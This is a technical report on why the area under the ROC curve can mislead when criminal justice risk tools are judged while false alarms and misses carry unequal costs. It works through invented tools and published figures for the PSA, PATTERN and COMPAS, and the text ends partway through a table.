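# AUC as a measure of accuracy in criminal justice risk assessment when the two kinds of error have unequal costs

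## Risk scores, their two kinds of error, and the ROC curve

A criminal justice risk assessment tool, or risk tool, scores each person's likelihood of a future event, usually a new arrest or a missed court date. Judges, prison staff and probation officers consult the scores when they set conditions of release, choose a sentence or decide how closely to supervise someone. A risk tool can make two kinds of error. In a false alarm, it marks someone as high risk when the event would not have happened. In a miss, it does not mark someone as high risk and the event happens. A false alarm may deprive a harmless person of some liberty, while a miss may leave a victim whom a different decision would have spared, and there is no obvious reason to give the two errors equal weight.

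Developers often defend a tool with a single figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It is 0.5 for a tool that does no better than chance and 1 for a tool that sorts people perfectly. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) describes how practitioners habitually accept a tool if its AUC exceeds some minimum and, when comparing several tools, prefer the one with the highest AUC. They can do both without saying how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Whether this omission does harm depends on what the AUC measures and how courts and prisons use the scores.

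### From a score to an action

Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020), in *Forks Over Knives*, trace forecasts of this kind back to parole decisions in the 1920s and report that over 200 tools are in use worldwide. The uses they list include pretrial detention, sentencing, parole, levels of probation supervision and security levels in prison.

American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) between arrest and trial. According to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the project Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the tool uses nine facts about a person, including age, pending charges, past convictions and past missed court dates. It adds up points separately for the risk of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. The totals for missed court dates and new arrests become scores from 1 to 6, and the total for violence becomes a "violence flag" that is either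 present or absent. Each locality writes a matrix that, according to APPR's *Promoting Success*, matches the two scores to presumptive levels of pretrial release. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) rules out detention and money bail as entries in the matrix, so a high score is supposed to lead to stricter release conditions rather than detention, though the judge can still decide otherwise.

Risk scores can make a sentence more lenient or more severe. Virginia's sentencing commission set out to divert 25% of prison-bound nonviolent offenders and used a risk tool to pick those with the lowest risk, according to *Using risk assessment to inform sentencing decisions for nonviolent offenders in Virginia*. With the state's tool for sex offenders, a score above a threshold moved the guidelines towards a longer sentence, but no score moved them towards a shorter one, according to *Paving a Path to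 Informed Sentencing Decisions*. A Pennsylvania statute, which FindLaw reproduces, provides for a risk instrument to help courts decide on a sentence within the legal limits.

Federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs). It has one scale for any rearrest or return to federal custody ("general recidivism") and another for violent rearrest, with separate versions for men and women. In the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), 39 points on the men's general scale is low risk and 40 is medium. That one point can delay a prisoner's release. Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit towards leaving prison early for every 30 days of programming, and those who stay at minimum or low risk on both scales earn five days more. People at medium or high risk must also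 petition the warden before their credits count, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the US Government Accountability Office. But a medium or high rating can also speed up access to treatment, because it is one of the factors that help a prisoner get a place in a programme, according to the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026).

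The number 40 is a cutoff that somebody had to choose. People who score at or above it are flagged as high risk and treated differently. A tool with several bands has several cutoffs, and "high risk" means only that a score is at or above one of them. Among men in PATTERN's high band on the general scale, 77.5% had a new arrest or returned to custody within three years. Among women in the high band on the violent scale, 21.4% had a new violent arrest. Different tools can also give the same person different ratings. Greene and colleagues mention an Iowa defendant who was rated high risk for a new sexual offence on one tool and average on another.

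### Four outcomes and the rates they give

Once a cutoff is set and enough time has passed, every scored person falls into one of four categories. A true positive is a flagged person who has the event, and a false positive is a flagged person who would not have had it. A false negative is an unflagged person who has the event, and a true negative is an unflagged person who does not. The event is whatever the records capture, such as an arrest. An arrest does not prove a crime, and many crimes lead to no arrest, but the usual measures of accuracy treat the record as the truth.

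The rates that matter here differ mostly in what they divide by:

- The true positive rate is the share of people who have the event whom the tool flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of people who do not have the event whom the tool flags.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the event.
- The base rate is the share of all scored people who have the event.

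It is easy to read a false positive rate as the chance that a flag is mistaken. PATTERN shows how far apart the two can be. If medium and high scores count as flags, the men's violent scale has a false positive rate of 0.38, by the National Institute of Justice's figures. Its positive predictive value is 0.32, which means that 68% of the flagged men had no violent arrest in the three years after release. On the men's general scale the false positive rate is 0.29 and only 32% of the flags are mistaken. The false positive rates are not very different. What separates the scales is the base rate, 18.9% for violent rearrest against 46.8% for general recidivism. Writing π for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

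positive predictive value = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

When few people have the event, even a modest false positive rate produces many more false alarms than correct flags, because it applies to the very large group of people who don't have the event.

Calibration is a different property, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. If a tool is calibrated, about 30% of the people to whom it assigns a 30% chance of rearrest are rearrested. A bare point total can't be checked for calibration until somebody attaches a probability to it.

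### Two invented tools

In a made-up example, two tools, A and B, score the same 1,000 people, all of them at liberty for the same period. Police rearrest 200 of them, so the base rate is 20%. Each tool sorts people into high, medium and low risk bands.

| Band | Tool A: rearrested | Tool A: not rearrested | Tool B: rearrested | Tool B: not rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 80 | 70 | 32 |
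| Medium | 90 | 240 | 50 | 240 |
| Low | 50 | 480 | 80 | 528 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 200 | 800 |

With three bands there are two cutoffs worth considering. A court can flag the high band alone, or the high and medium bands together.

| Tool and flagged bands | People flagged | False positive rate | True positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 140 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
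| A, high and medium | 470 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| B, high | 102 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| B, high and medium | 392 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all cutoffs. University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification* traces the name, receiver operating characteristic, to wartime work on how well operators told aircraft from noise on radar. Every ROC curve starts at (0, 0), where the cutoff is so high that the tool flags nobody, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everybody. With the false positive rate first, tool A's curve passes through (0.10, 0.30) and (0.40, 0.75), and tool B's passes through (0.04, 0.35) and (0.34, 0.60). A useless tool's curve would follow the diagonal, because the tool would flag the same share of both groups at every cutoff. A perfect tool's curve would go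 straight up the left edge and then along the top.

Straight lines join the points and show the results of flagging only a random share of a band. For example, a court that flagged tool A's high band and a random half of its medium band would be at (0.25, 0.525), halfway between A's two middle points.

Under straight lines the area splits into a triangle and two trapezoids, and the area of each is its width times its average height:

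A: 0.10 × 0.30/2 + 0.30 × (0.30 + 0.75)/2 + 0.60 × (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.0150 + 0.1575 + 0.5250 = 0.6975

B: 0.04 × 0.35/2 + 0.30 × (0.35 + 0.60)/2 + 0.66 × (0.60 + 1)/2 = 0.0070 + 0.1425 + 0.5280 = 0.6775

Tool A therefore has the higher AUC, by 0.02. In both sums, the last term makes up at least three quarters of the total. That term covers false positive rates that the tools reach only by flagging people in their low-risk bands.

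A has the larger area, but B has the higher true positive rate at false positive rates below 0.25, where the curves cross. At a false positive rate of 0.10, A's true positive rate is 0.30 and B's is 0.40. Above 0.25 A's is higher, and at a false positive rate of 0.40 it is 0.75, compared with about 0.64 for B. The curves cross at a true positive rate of 0.525. A reaches that point by flagging its high band and a random half of its medium band, and B by flagging its high band and a random 70% of its medium band. Each tool then flags 105 of the 200 people with a new arrest and 200 of the 800 without one.

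### What the area means

Hanley and McNeil (1982) showed in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that the area also equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a disease gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. In their example, a single reader rated CT images from 51 abnormal and 58 normal patients on a five-point scale. With one point for each pair in which the abnormal image was rated more suspicious and half a point for each tie, the reader scored 2,642 out of a possible 2,958, or 0.893. The trapezoid method gave the same area. The equality does not depend on how the ratings are distributed.

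The same count works for the invented tools. Pairing each of the 200 people with a new arrest with each of the 800 without gives 160,000 pairs. With tool A, the person with the new arrest is in a higher band in 86,400 pairs and in the same band in 50,400. Counting each tie as half a win gives a total of 111,600, which is 0.6975 of all the pairs. Tool B has 80,160 wins and 56,480 ties, which gives 0.6775. The AUC therefore measures how well a tool ranks people. It is the share of pairs in which the person who goes on to have the event has the higher score, with ties counted as half. A judge doesn't compare people in pairs, but has to decide whether one person's score is high enough to justify doing something.

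The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves it the same. Suppose tool A reports a probability for each band and is perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 people, with 0.43 for the high band, 0.27 for the medium and 0.09 for the low. If every probability is then halved, to about 0.21, 0.14 and 0.05, the tool predicts 100 rearrests where there are 200, but its AUC is still 0.6975. A court that flags people at a probability of 0.25 or more would flag 470 people before the change and no one after it.

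Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues do the same with a tool that has three risk groups. They halve the scores but keep the old cutoffs, which moves medium-risk people into the lowest group and high-risk people into the middle one. The AUC is a perfect 1 before and after. The problem also arises with real tools. In its review of PATTERN, the National Institute of Justice reports AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776 at prisoners' last assessment before release, but it also finds that the general scales overpredict risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. Both findings can be true because a tool can rank people fairly well and still assign the wrong level of risk to whole groups.

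The AUC also does not reflect where the cutoff is set, so two scales with nearly equal AUCs can make very different mixes of errors. PATTERN's general scales for men and women have three-year AUCs of 0.775 and 0.776. At the cutoff between low and medium risk, the men's scale misses 30% of those who reoffend or return to custody and flags 29% of those who do not, while the women's scale misses 64% and flags 11%.

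According to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, agencies typically choose a tool by its AUC and set the cutoffs only afterwards. An agency that did this would choose tool A, which has the higher AUC, even though tool B might be better at the cutoff it later set. If the agency flagged only the high band, tool A would flag 60 people whom police go on to rearrest and 80 whom they do not. Tool B would flag 70 and 32, which is better on both counts. If the agency also flagged the medium band, A would correctly flag 150 people to B's 120, but it would also produce 320 false positives to B's 272.

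## How the costs of the two errors determine the cutoff

An agency that picks tool A for its higher AUC has still not decided whom to flag, and it may have picked the wrong tool. To choose a tool and a cutoff, it has to specify how many false positives are as bad as one false negative. This number is the cost ratio, k. At k = 4, a false negative is as bad as four false positives, and at k = 0.5, it is half as bad as one. People disagree about the right value for a court or a prison, but the calculation is the same for any value.

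If only errors have costs, the loss from using a tool at a given cutoff is

loss = false positives + k × false negatives

The unit of loss is one false positive, so neither error needs a dollar value. Dividing the total loss by the number of people scored gives the expected loss, which is the average loss per person from the tool's errors.

### The threshold probability

Suppose a person has probability p of being rearrested. If the court flags this person, it makes a false positive with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. If it does not, it makes a false negative with probability p, at an expected cost of k × p. Flagging is the better choice when

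1 − p < k × p, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + k)

The threshold probability, at which flagging and not flagging are equally good, is 1/(1 + k). It is 67% at k = 0.5, 50% at k = 1, 20% at k = 4 and 10% at k = 9. A court that uses k = 4 should therefore flag someone with a 25% chance of rearrest, even though the flag will probably be a false alarm.

The rule only works if the predicted probabilities are accurate. For a calibrated model, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) writes the cost of a false positive as c and the cost of a false negative as 1 − c, and the best cutoff is c, which equals 1/(1 + k). When a tool produces only points, or inaccurate probabilities, an agency can look up how often the event occurred among people at each score and flag the scores where that rate is above 1/(1 + k).

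When k = 1, the loss is the number of mistakes, so minimising it is the same as maximising accuracy, the share of correct decisions. Flores and colleagues object that in sentencing this treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which most legal and ethical frameworks do not. Accuracy was still the most common measure in the papers they surveyed from two large 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and one on fairness and accountability.

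### Tools A and B with stated costs

For the 1,000 people in the invented example, of whom police rearrest 200, the losses are as follows.

| Whom the court flags | False positives | False negatives | Loss at k = 0.5 | Loss at k = 1 | Loss at k = 4 | Loss at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| A, high | 80 | 140 | 150 | 220 | 640 | 1,480 |
| A, high and medium | 320 | 50 | 345 | 370 | 520 | 820 |
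| B, high | 32 | 130 | 97 | 162 | 552 | 1,332 |
| B, high and medium | 272 | 80 | 312 | 352 | 592 | 1,072 |
| Everybody | 800 | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

At k = 1, the best choice is to flag B's high band, with a loss of 162. Tool A doesn't help at this ratio, because flagging nobody gives a lower loss (200) than flagging A's high band (220). At k = 4, A is the better tool, and flagging its high and medium bands gives the lowest loss, 520, compared with 552 for B's high band. At k = 0.5, flagging B's high band is only slightly better than flagging nobody, with a loss of 97 compared with 100.

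A has the higher AUC whatever the value of k, but B is the better tool when k is between about 0.46 and 3.6, and A is better only between 3.6 and 9.6. At k = 3.6, the loss from flagging B's high band (32 + 130k) equals the loss from flagging A's high and medium bands (320 + 50k). Below 0.46 the court minimises its loss by flagging nobody, and above 9.6 by flagging everybody, so it needs neither tool outside those limits.

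At k = 4 the threshold probability is 20%. The court should therefore flag A's high and medium bands but only B's high band, because 27% of people in A's medium band are rearrested, compared with 17% in B's. Each band should be compared with the threshold separately. The rearrest rate for B's high and medium bands together is 31%, but only because the high band raises the average. Flagging B's medium band as well would prevent 50 misses, which are as bad as 200 false positives, but would add 240 false positives.

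Real users may well have a k so high that a tool does not change what they do. Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, imagines clinicians using an instrument with an AUC of 0.83, well above the average for such tools, on 320 psychiatric inpatients, 80 of whom will commit a serious act of violence. One cutoff puts 120 patients in a high-risk group, where half are violent, and 200 in a low-risk group, where 10% are. Mossman argues that in many situations clinicians would treat a patient with a 10% risk much like one with a 50% risk. Clinicians who do so have a threshold probability of 10% or less, so their k is at least 9, and they would take precautions with all 320 patients whether or not they had the instrument. A lower cutoff would help somewhat, because it separates out 96 patients with a risk of about 4%, and a clinician whose k was 15 could skip precautions for them.

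### When correct decisions also have costs

Counting only errors treats a correct flag as free. That is hard to accept when the flag leads to detention, because a person who would have reoffended also loses their liberty, and the public pays for the cell either way. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives each of the four outcomes its own cost. If C stands for cost and the initials for the outcome, flagging is the better choice when

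(1 − p) × (C_FP − C_TN) < p × (C_FN − C_TP)

The left side is the extra cost of flagging someone who would not have had the event, and the right side is the extra cost of failing to flag someone who would. The threshold probability is still 1/(1 + k), with

k = (C_FN − C_TP) / (C_FP − C_TN)

Elkan points out that the costs affect the decision through only one number, however many costs there are. Flagging a harmless person must cost more than leaving that person alone, and failing to flag a dangerous person must cost more than flagging them. If only the first condition failed, the best policy would be to flag everybody.

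Suppose that detaining anyone costs 1 and that a new offence by a released person costs H. A correct flag then costs as much as a false positive, so the cost ratio k is H − 1 and the threshold probability is 1/H. A judge who thinks that one offence is as bad as four detentions should use k = 3 and detain people whose risk is above 25%. If the judge overlooked the cost of correct detentions and set k at 4, the threshold would be 20%. In the invented example, the judge would also choose the wrong tool, because A is better at k = 4 but has a higher loss than B at k = 3 (470 compared with 422). Someone who thinks that detention is less regrettable when the person would have reoffended would choose a k between 3 and 4.

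Elkan found a similar mistake in a well-known dataset on German bank loans. Its published costs are 1 for refusing a loan to a good customer and 0 for refusing one to a bad customer. But the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal, so the two costs should be equal. The error comes from measuring some costs against what the bank has now and others against what it could have earned. A cost table for detention can go wrong in the same way if it counts lost liberty for some detained people but not others.

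### The slope of the ROC curve at the best cutoff

The best cutoff can also be found on the ROC curve. With π for the base rate, the expected loss per person scored is

(1 − π) × FPR + k × π × (1 − TPR)

When an agency lowers the cutoff a little, it flags a few more people, and both rates rise. The change is worth making as long as k × π × (rise in TPR) is larger than (1 − π) × (rise in FPR). The rise in TPR divided by the rise in FPR is the slope of the curve, so the agency should keep lowering the cutoff until the slope has fallen to

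(1 − π) / (π × k)

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give a version of the formula with separate costs and benefits for the four outcomes. They credit it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for detecting electronic signals. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also give the formula, but they swap the number of people who have the event and the number who do not. This swap would make an agency relax its cutoff as the event became rarer, when it should tighten it.

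On a plot of the ROC curve, all points with the same expected loss lie on a straight line with this slope. Provost and Fawcett use such lines in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* to compare several classifiers at once. They stretch an imaginary string over the top of all the curves, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and show that a point below the string is never the best choice, whatever the costs and the base rate. For the invented tools, the string touches only two points between its ends, one for B's high band and one for A's high and medium bands together. Its three straight pieces have slopes of 8.75, 1.11 and 0.42. At a base rate of 20% the required slope is 4/k, which equals those slopes at k = 0.46, 3.6 and 9.6, where the best choice changes. No value of k makes A's high band alone, or B's high and medium bands together, the best choice. An agency that expects its costs to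 change could keep both tools and switch between them.

The slope at any score also equals the share of people with the event who get that score, divided by the share of people without the event who get it. This is the likelihood ratio of the score, as *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh) shows for medical tests. In tool A, 45% of the people whom police rearrest are in the medium band, compared with 30% of the others, so the band's likelihood ratio is 1.5. The court should flag the band at k = 4, where the required ratio is 1, but not at k = 2, where the required ratio is 2.

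Bayes' theorem connects the likelihood ratio to the threshold probability. Before seeing the score, the odds of rearrest are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Multiplying by the medium band's likelihood ratio of 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, or a probability of 27%, which is the rate in A's medium band. The threshold probability corresponds to odds of 1/k, so a score's likelihood ratio must be large enough to raise the starting odds to 1/k. When the event is rare, the starting odds are low and the likelihood ratio has to be higher.

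In a medical example from the National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening*, missing a case of a slow-growing cancer loses half a year of life and a false alarm loses a twentieth of a year, so k is 10. If 10% of the population has the disease, the slope at the best cutoff is 0.90, and the test catches 80% of cases with a false positive rate of 17%. If 1% has it, the slope at the best cutoff is 9.9, and the test catches 42% of cases with a false positive rate of 1%. The test, the costs and the threshold probability (about 9%) are the same in both populations. A county that copies its cutoff from a place where rearrest is more common may therefore set it too low, even if officials in both places agree on k.

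Every choice of cutoff also implies a judgement about the relative cost of the two errors, whether or not anyone has stated it, as Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues stress. Swets and colleagues report the counts for one example, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a tool built on over 600 men from a maximum-security hospital in Canada. Over an average of about seven years after discharge, 115 of the 209 men with high scores committed a new violent offence, as did 76 of the 409 with low scores. Flagging the high group produces 115 hits and 94 false positives, which is better than flagging nobody if k, the cost of a false negative relative to a false positive, is above 0.82. Flagging the low group as well adds 76 hits and 333 false positives, which is worthwhile only if k is above 4.4. Anyone who flags just the high group is therefore acting as if k were between 0.82 and 4.4, a range that the tool's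 AUC of 0.76 does not narrow.

### The price of casting a wider net

Wheeler's *How wide to make the net in actuarial tools?* applies the same reasoning to a violence risk tool that he assessed for a police department. The department took roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores, and its analysts then used intelligence and their own judgement to choose a small number of them for a list of chronic offenders. In a sample of over 200,000 people, 100 were violent. Of those 100, 30 were among the 1,000 people with the highest scores and 60 were among the top 6,000. After that the ROC curve flattened out, and the question was whether analysts should review 6,000 people instead of 1,000.

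| Group reviewed | Violent people found | False positives | False positives per violent person found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 30 | 970 | 32 |
| Next 5,000 | 30 | 4,970 | 166 |
| Top 6,000 in all | 60 | 5,940 | 99 |

The wider net is worth it if missing a violent person is more than about 166 times as bad as reviewing a harmless one. Someone who used the average for all 6,000 people would put the break-even point at 99 and, at a k of 120, would wrongly widen the net, raising the loss from 9,370 to 10,740. The figure of 166 is itself an average over 5,000 people, and the break-even point was presumably lower near the top of that group and higher near the bottom, so the best cutoff could lie between the narrower and wider ones.

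Most false positives in this case do little harm, since they take up only an analyst's time. Wheeler thinks that with the same numbers a wider net would probably not be worthwhile if the decision were about keeping people in prison. He also notes that prison almost entirely prevents violence against the public while it lasts, whereas police interventions prevent much less. This difference greatly affects the calculation. If follow-up prevented one in ten of the violent acts by people whom the wider net found, the department would have to do 5,000 extra reviews to prevent three acts, or about 1,700 reviews for each.

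### Rare violence

Wheeler's top 1,000 scores have a likelihood ratio of about 62, which means that violent people were about 62 times as likely as others to be in that group. Yet 97% of the people in it were not violent, because only one person in 2,000 overall was violent. Mossman describes an accurate airport metal detector that gives about 100 false alarms for every weapon it finds, if one passenger in 1,000 is armed. Passengers accept this because a false alarm delays them by a few seconds, but they would not accept it if each alarm led to a week in jail.

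Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, applies the argument to violence before trial. He starts from a target for the positive predictive value, α, and proves that a flag can reach it only if

likelihood ratio ≥ α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π

where the likelihood ratio is TPR/FPR for all flagged people together. The algebra is standard in epidemiology, as he says himself, and what he adds is the numbers for pretrial tools. He puts the rate of rearrest for a violent felony before trial at 2% to 5% in most places. At 3%, a flag that is right half the time needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32.3. At 5% it needs 19, and at 2% it needs 49.

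Pollanen examines a real commercial risk tool, COMPAS, using scores and outcomes that the news organisation ProPublica published for 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS gave its high-risk flag for violence to 39.6% of those who went on to have a violent rearrest and 9.2% of those who did not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 5.8. In these data 17.3% of people had a violent rearrest, defined more broadly than is usual before trial, and 47% of the flags were right. With the same likelihood ratio and a base rate of 3%, 12% of the flags would be right, so a court would detain 8.5 flagged people for each violent offence it prevented. This projection assumes that the likelihood ratio would be the same for a rarer and more serious kind of violence, which cannot be tested with the Broward data.

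A stricter cutoff usually raises the likelihood ratio, so the figure of 4.3 for COMPAS depends on the cutoff. In the invented example, tool B has a likelihood ratio of 8.75 for its high band and about 1.8 for its high and medium bands together. Pollanen accepts this for the Public Safety Assessment, whose AUC for violence was 0.64 to 0.66 in a statewide study, but argues that a cutoff strict enough for half the flags to be right would flag very few people and miss most of the violence. Recalibration doesn't help, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

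This argument depends heavily on the 50% target. Pollanen takes it from the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", as an analogy rather than a rule of detention law. If only errors have costs, the target amounts to k = 1, so that missing a violent felony is no worse than flagging one harmless person. At other cost ratios, the required likelihood ratio is 32.3 divided by k, so the COMPAS figure of 4.3 would make flagging better than doing nothing if k were above 7.5. If correct detentions also have a cost, one violent offence would have to be worse than 8.5 detentions. People will disagree about whether it is, and a likelihood ratio cannot settle that disagreement because it is about values. Passing this test would not show that the cutoff is in the right place, because the test covers the whole flagged group, and the people just above the cutoff will usually have a lower risk than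 the group's average.

Pollanen also argues that heavy policing lowers the likelihood ratio a tool can reach. Many tools add up recorded facts such as past arrests. If police record more of these facts about one group, more of its harmless members will score above the cutoff. In an example where both groups have a base rate of 3%, the tool flags 62.4% of violent people in each group, but the false positive rate is 1.1% in the less policed group and 14.8% in the other. As a result, 64% of flags are correct in the first group and 11% in the second. The model is deliberately simple and assumes that extra policing adds nothing to the records of people who go on to be violent. In the Broward data, the false positive rate for violence was 14.2% for Black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants. This fits the argument, but Pollanen does not claim it shows that policing is the cause.

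The strongest objection, in Pollanen's view, is that his base rates come from people whom judges released. If judges detain the most dangerous defendants, the rate among all defendants would be higher. Pollanen replies that this makes his analysis conservative, but it does the opposite, because a higher base rate lowers the likelihood ratio that a flag needs. His better reply is that even if the true rate were 6% instead of 3%, the required ratio at a 50% target would still be about 16, while by his reading of the published studies current tools reach only 2 to 6 at the cutoffs in use. He limits the conclusion to decisions such as detention, which take away someone's liberty based on an individual prediction. If the flag led only to a text message about a court date, a false positive would do very little harm and k could be in the hundreds.

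## What weights the AUC gives to the two errors

The AUC gives the two errors equal weight in some senses, and these have very different consequences for a court. People who use the AUC often say that it weighs the errors equally, and Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, remarks that analyses based on ROC curves typically do so. But the AUC can rank tools differently from a comparison at k = 1. Tool A has the higher AUC, although the comparison at k = 1 favours tool B, which makes fewer mistakes in total when a court uses each tool at its best cutoff.

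### The AUC as a ranking

The AUC counts pairs of people, one with the event and one without. The count cannot include the costs of errors, because there are no errors until somebody sets a cutoff. Suppose police will rearrest one person who scores 3 but not another who scores 5. With a cutoff of 4, the court misses the first person and wrongly flags the second. With a cutoff of 2, it flags both and makes only the false positive. With a cutoff of 6, it flags neither and makes only the miss. The pair lowers the AUC by the same amount whichever cutoff the court uses.

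The count is also symmetric. If a developer relabelled the outcome so that staying free of arrest became the event, and reversed the scores to match, the AUC would not change. A tool therefore has the same AUC whether an agency mainly fears releasing dangerous people or detaining harmless ones. The common statement is safest in this sense, but it then describes an absence of weights.

"Equal weight" can also refer to how the AUC treats different false positives. According to *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), it weighs them all equally, whatever their scores. The invented tools come close to this, even with only three bands. Moving one harmless person from A's high band to its medium band adds 75 points to A's total of 111,600 from 160,000 pairs. Moving one from the medium band to the low band adds 70. For a court that flags only the high band, the first move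 removes a false positive and the second changes nothing.

### The exchange rate with a single cutoff

The AUC acquires definite weights when a tool has only two possible results, like the violence flag of the Public Safety Assessment. A random pair then counts as a win if the tool flags the person with the event and does not flag the other, and as a tie if it flags both or neither. With half credit for ties,

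AUC = TPR × (1 − FPR) + ½ × [TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR)] = ½ × [TPR + (1 − FPR)]

Here 1 − FPR is the true negative rate, the share of people without the event whom the tool does not flag. So the AUC equals balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate.

Muschelli gives the proof and illustrates it with 169 people. The test is positive for 50 of the 85 who have the outcome and negative for 52 of the 84 who do not, so the two rates are 0.588 and 0.619. The AUC is the mean of these rates, 0.604, if ties receive credit, and their product, 0.364, if they do not. Muschelli found that one command in the statistics program Stata reports the higher figure and another the lower, so readers may want to check how a published AUC for a yes-or-no flag treats ties.

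Equal weight for the two rates is not equal weight for the two errors, because the rates have different denominators. In the invented example, 800 people are not rearrested and 200 are. One more false positive lowers the true negative rate by 1/800, and one more miss lowers the true positive rate by 1/200. A miss therefore does as much damage to the AUC as four false positives. In general, the AUC of a single cutoff implies a cost ratio of

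k = (1 − π) / π

which is 4 at a base rate of 20% and 5.7 at a base rate of 15%. The losses at k = 4 confirm this. As single cutoffs, A's high and medium bands together have an AUC of 0.675, B's high band 0.655, B's high and medium bands 0.63 and A's high band 0.60. The losses at k = 4 are 520, 552, 592 and 640, and each is 1,600 times the shortfall of the AUC from 1.

The same calculation works for the COMPAS scores that ProPublica published for Broward County. The tool's high-risk flag for violence went to 39.6% of the people who had a violent rearrest and 9.2% of the others, which gives the flag on its own an AUC of 0.652. At the base rate of 17.3%, one missed violent rearrest lowers this AUC as much as 4.8 false alarms. That ratio comes from how often police in Broward County made such arrests rather than from a choice anyone made.

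The number of false alarms that a miss counts as depends on the base rate, so it can change for reasons unrelated to harm. If someone reduced PATTERN's two scales for men to one cutoff each, a miss would count as 1.1 false alarms on the general scale and 4.3 on the violent scale. The figure is higher for violence only because violent rearrest is rarer, and it would be just as high for missed appointments if they were equally rare. The figure also depends on how long a study follows people. If police rearrest 20% of a group within one year and 40% within three, a miss counts as four false alarms in a one-year study and one and a half in a three-year study of the same people.

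Some analysts adopt these weights on purpose, by setting the cost of each error in inverse proportion to the size of the group in which it can occur. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, calls this choice almost certainly inappropriate, because analysts make it for convenience and do not consider how severe the errors are. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, observe, however, that people usually want to detect rare events, so a miss tends to cost more when the event is rare. This is plausible when one compares different kinds of event, such as a rare disease and the common cold. It doesn't justify weighting the errors differently in two counties that use the same tool, since a violent offence does its victim no more harm where such offences are rare.

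### Hand's average over cost ratios

With more than one cutoff, the AUC no longer corresponds to a single exchange rate. In an example from Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, five of ten people have the event, so a single cutoff would imply k = 1. Two classifiers each flag the five highest-scoring people. The first makes two false positives and two misses, and the second makes one of each. Yet the first has an AUC of 0.84 and the second 0.64. No weighting of the errors at that cutoff would favor the first classifier, because it makes more errors of both kinds. Its higher AUC must come from other cutoffs, which suit other cost ratios.

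Hand worked out which cost ratios these are if the user always picks the best cutoff. It helps to scale the costs so that they add up to 1. A false positive costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, where c = 1/(1 + k). The expected loss per person at a given cutoff is then

c × (1 − π) × FPR + (1 − c) × π × (1 − TPR)

This is the earlier loss per person divided by 1 + k, so for any fixed cost ratio it ranks tools and cutoffs in the same order.

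When costs are known, the best cutoff flags people whose probability of the event is above c. Each score is therefore borderline at exactly one value of c, which is the rate of the event among people with that score. In A's medium band, police rearrest 90 people and not the other 240, so the band is borderline at c = 0.27, or k = 240/90 = 2.67. At that cost ratio, the court has the same loss whether it flags the whole band, none of it or a random half.

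If the costs are unknown, an analyst can take the lowest possible loss at each of several values of c and average them, giving more weight to the values that seem more likely or more important. Suppose that the weight of each value is the share of people who get the corresponding score. Write e for the share of people with the event who get a certain score and n for the share of people without the event who get it. The share of all people with that score is πe + (1 − π)n, and the corresponding c is πe divided by this sum. The weight times c is therefore just πe, and the weight times 1 − c is (1 − π)n. Putting these into the formula for the loss, the score contributes

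π × (1 − π) × [e × FPR + n × (1 − TPR)]

to the average, where the two rates are those that result from flagging everyone with a higher score and a random half of the people with this one.

The last step is to add up the contributions of all the scores. The sum of e × FPR is the chance that a random person without the event outscores a random person with it, with ties counting half. That is 1 − AUC. The sum of n × (1 − TPR) is the same chance, worked out from the other person's side. The result is

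average loss = 2 × π × (1 − π) × (1 − AUC)

Hand uses integrals to prove this for continuous scores. Flores and colleagues restate it with c as the cost of a false positive, as this report does. The calculation for the invented tools is short.

| Tool and band | Borderline k | c | Weight | Lowest loss | Weight × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 9.6 | 0.094 | 0.53 | 0.0755 | 0.0400 |
| A, medium | 2.67 | 0.273 | 0.33 | 0.1236 | 0.0408 |
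| A, high | 1.33 | 0.429 | 0.14 | 0.1143 | 0.0160 |
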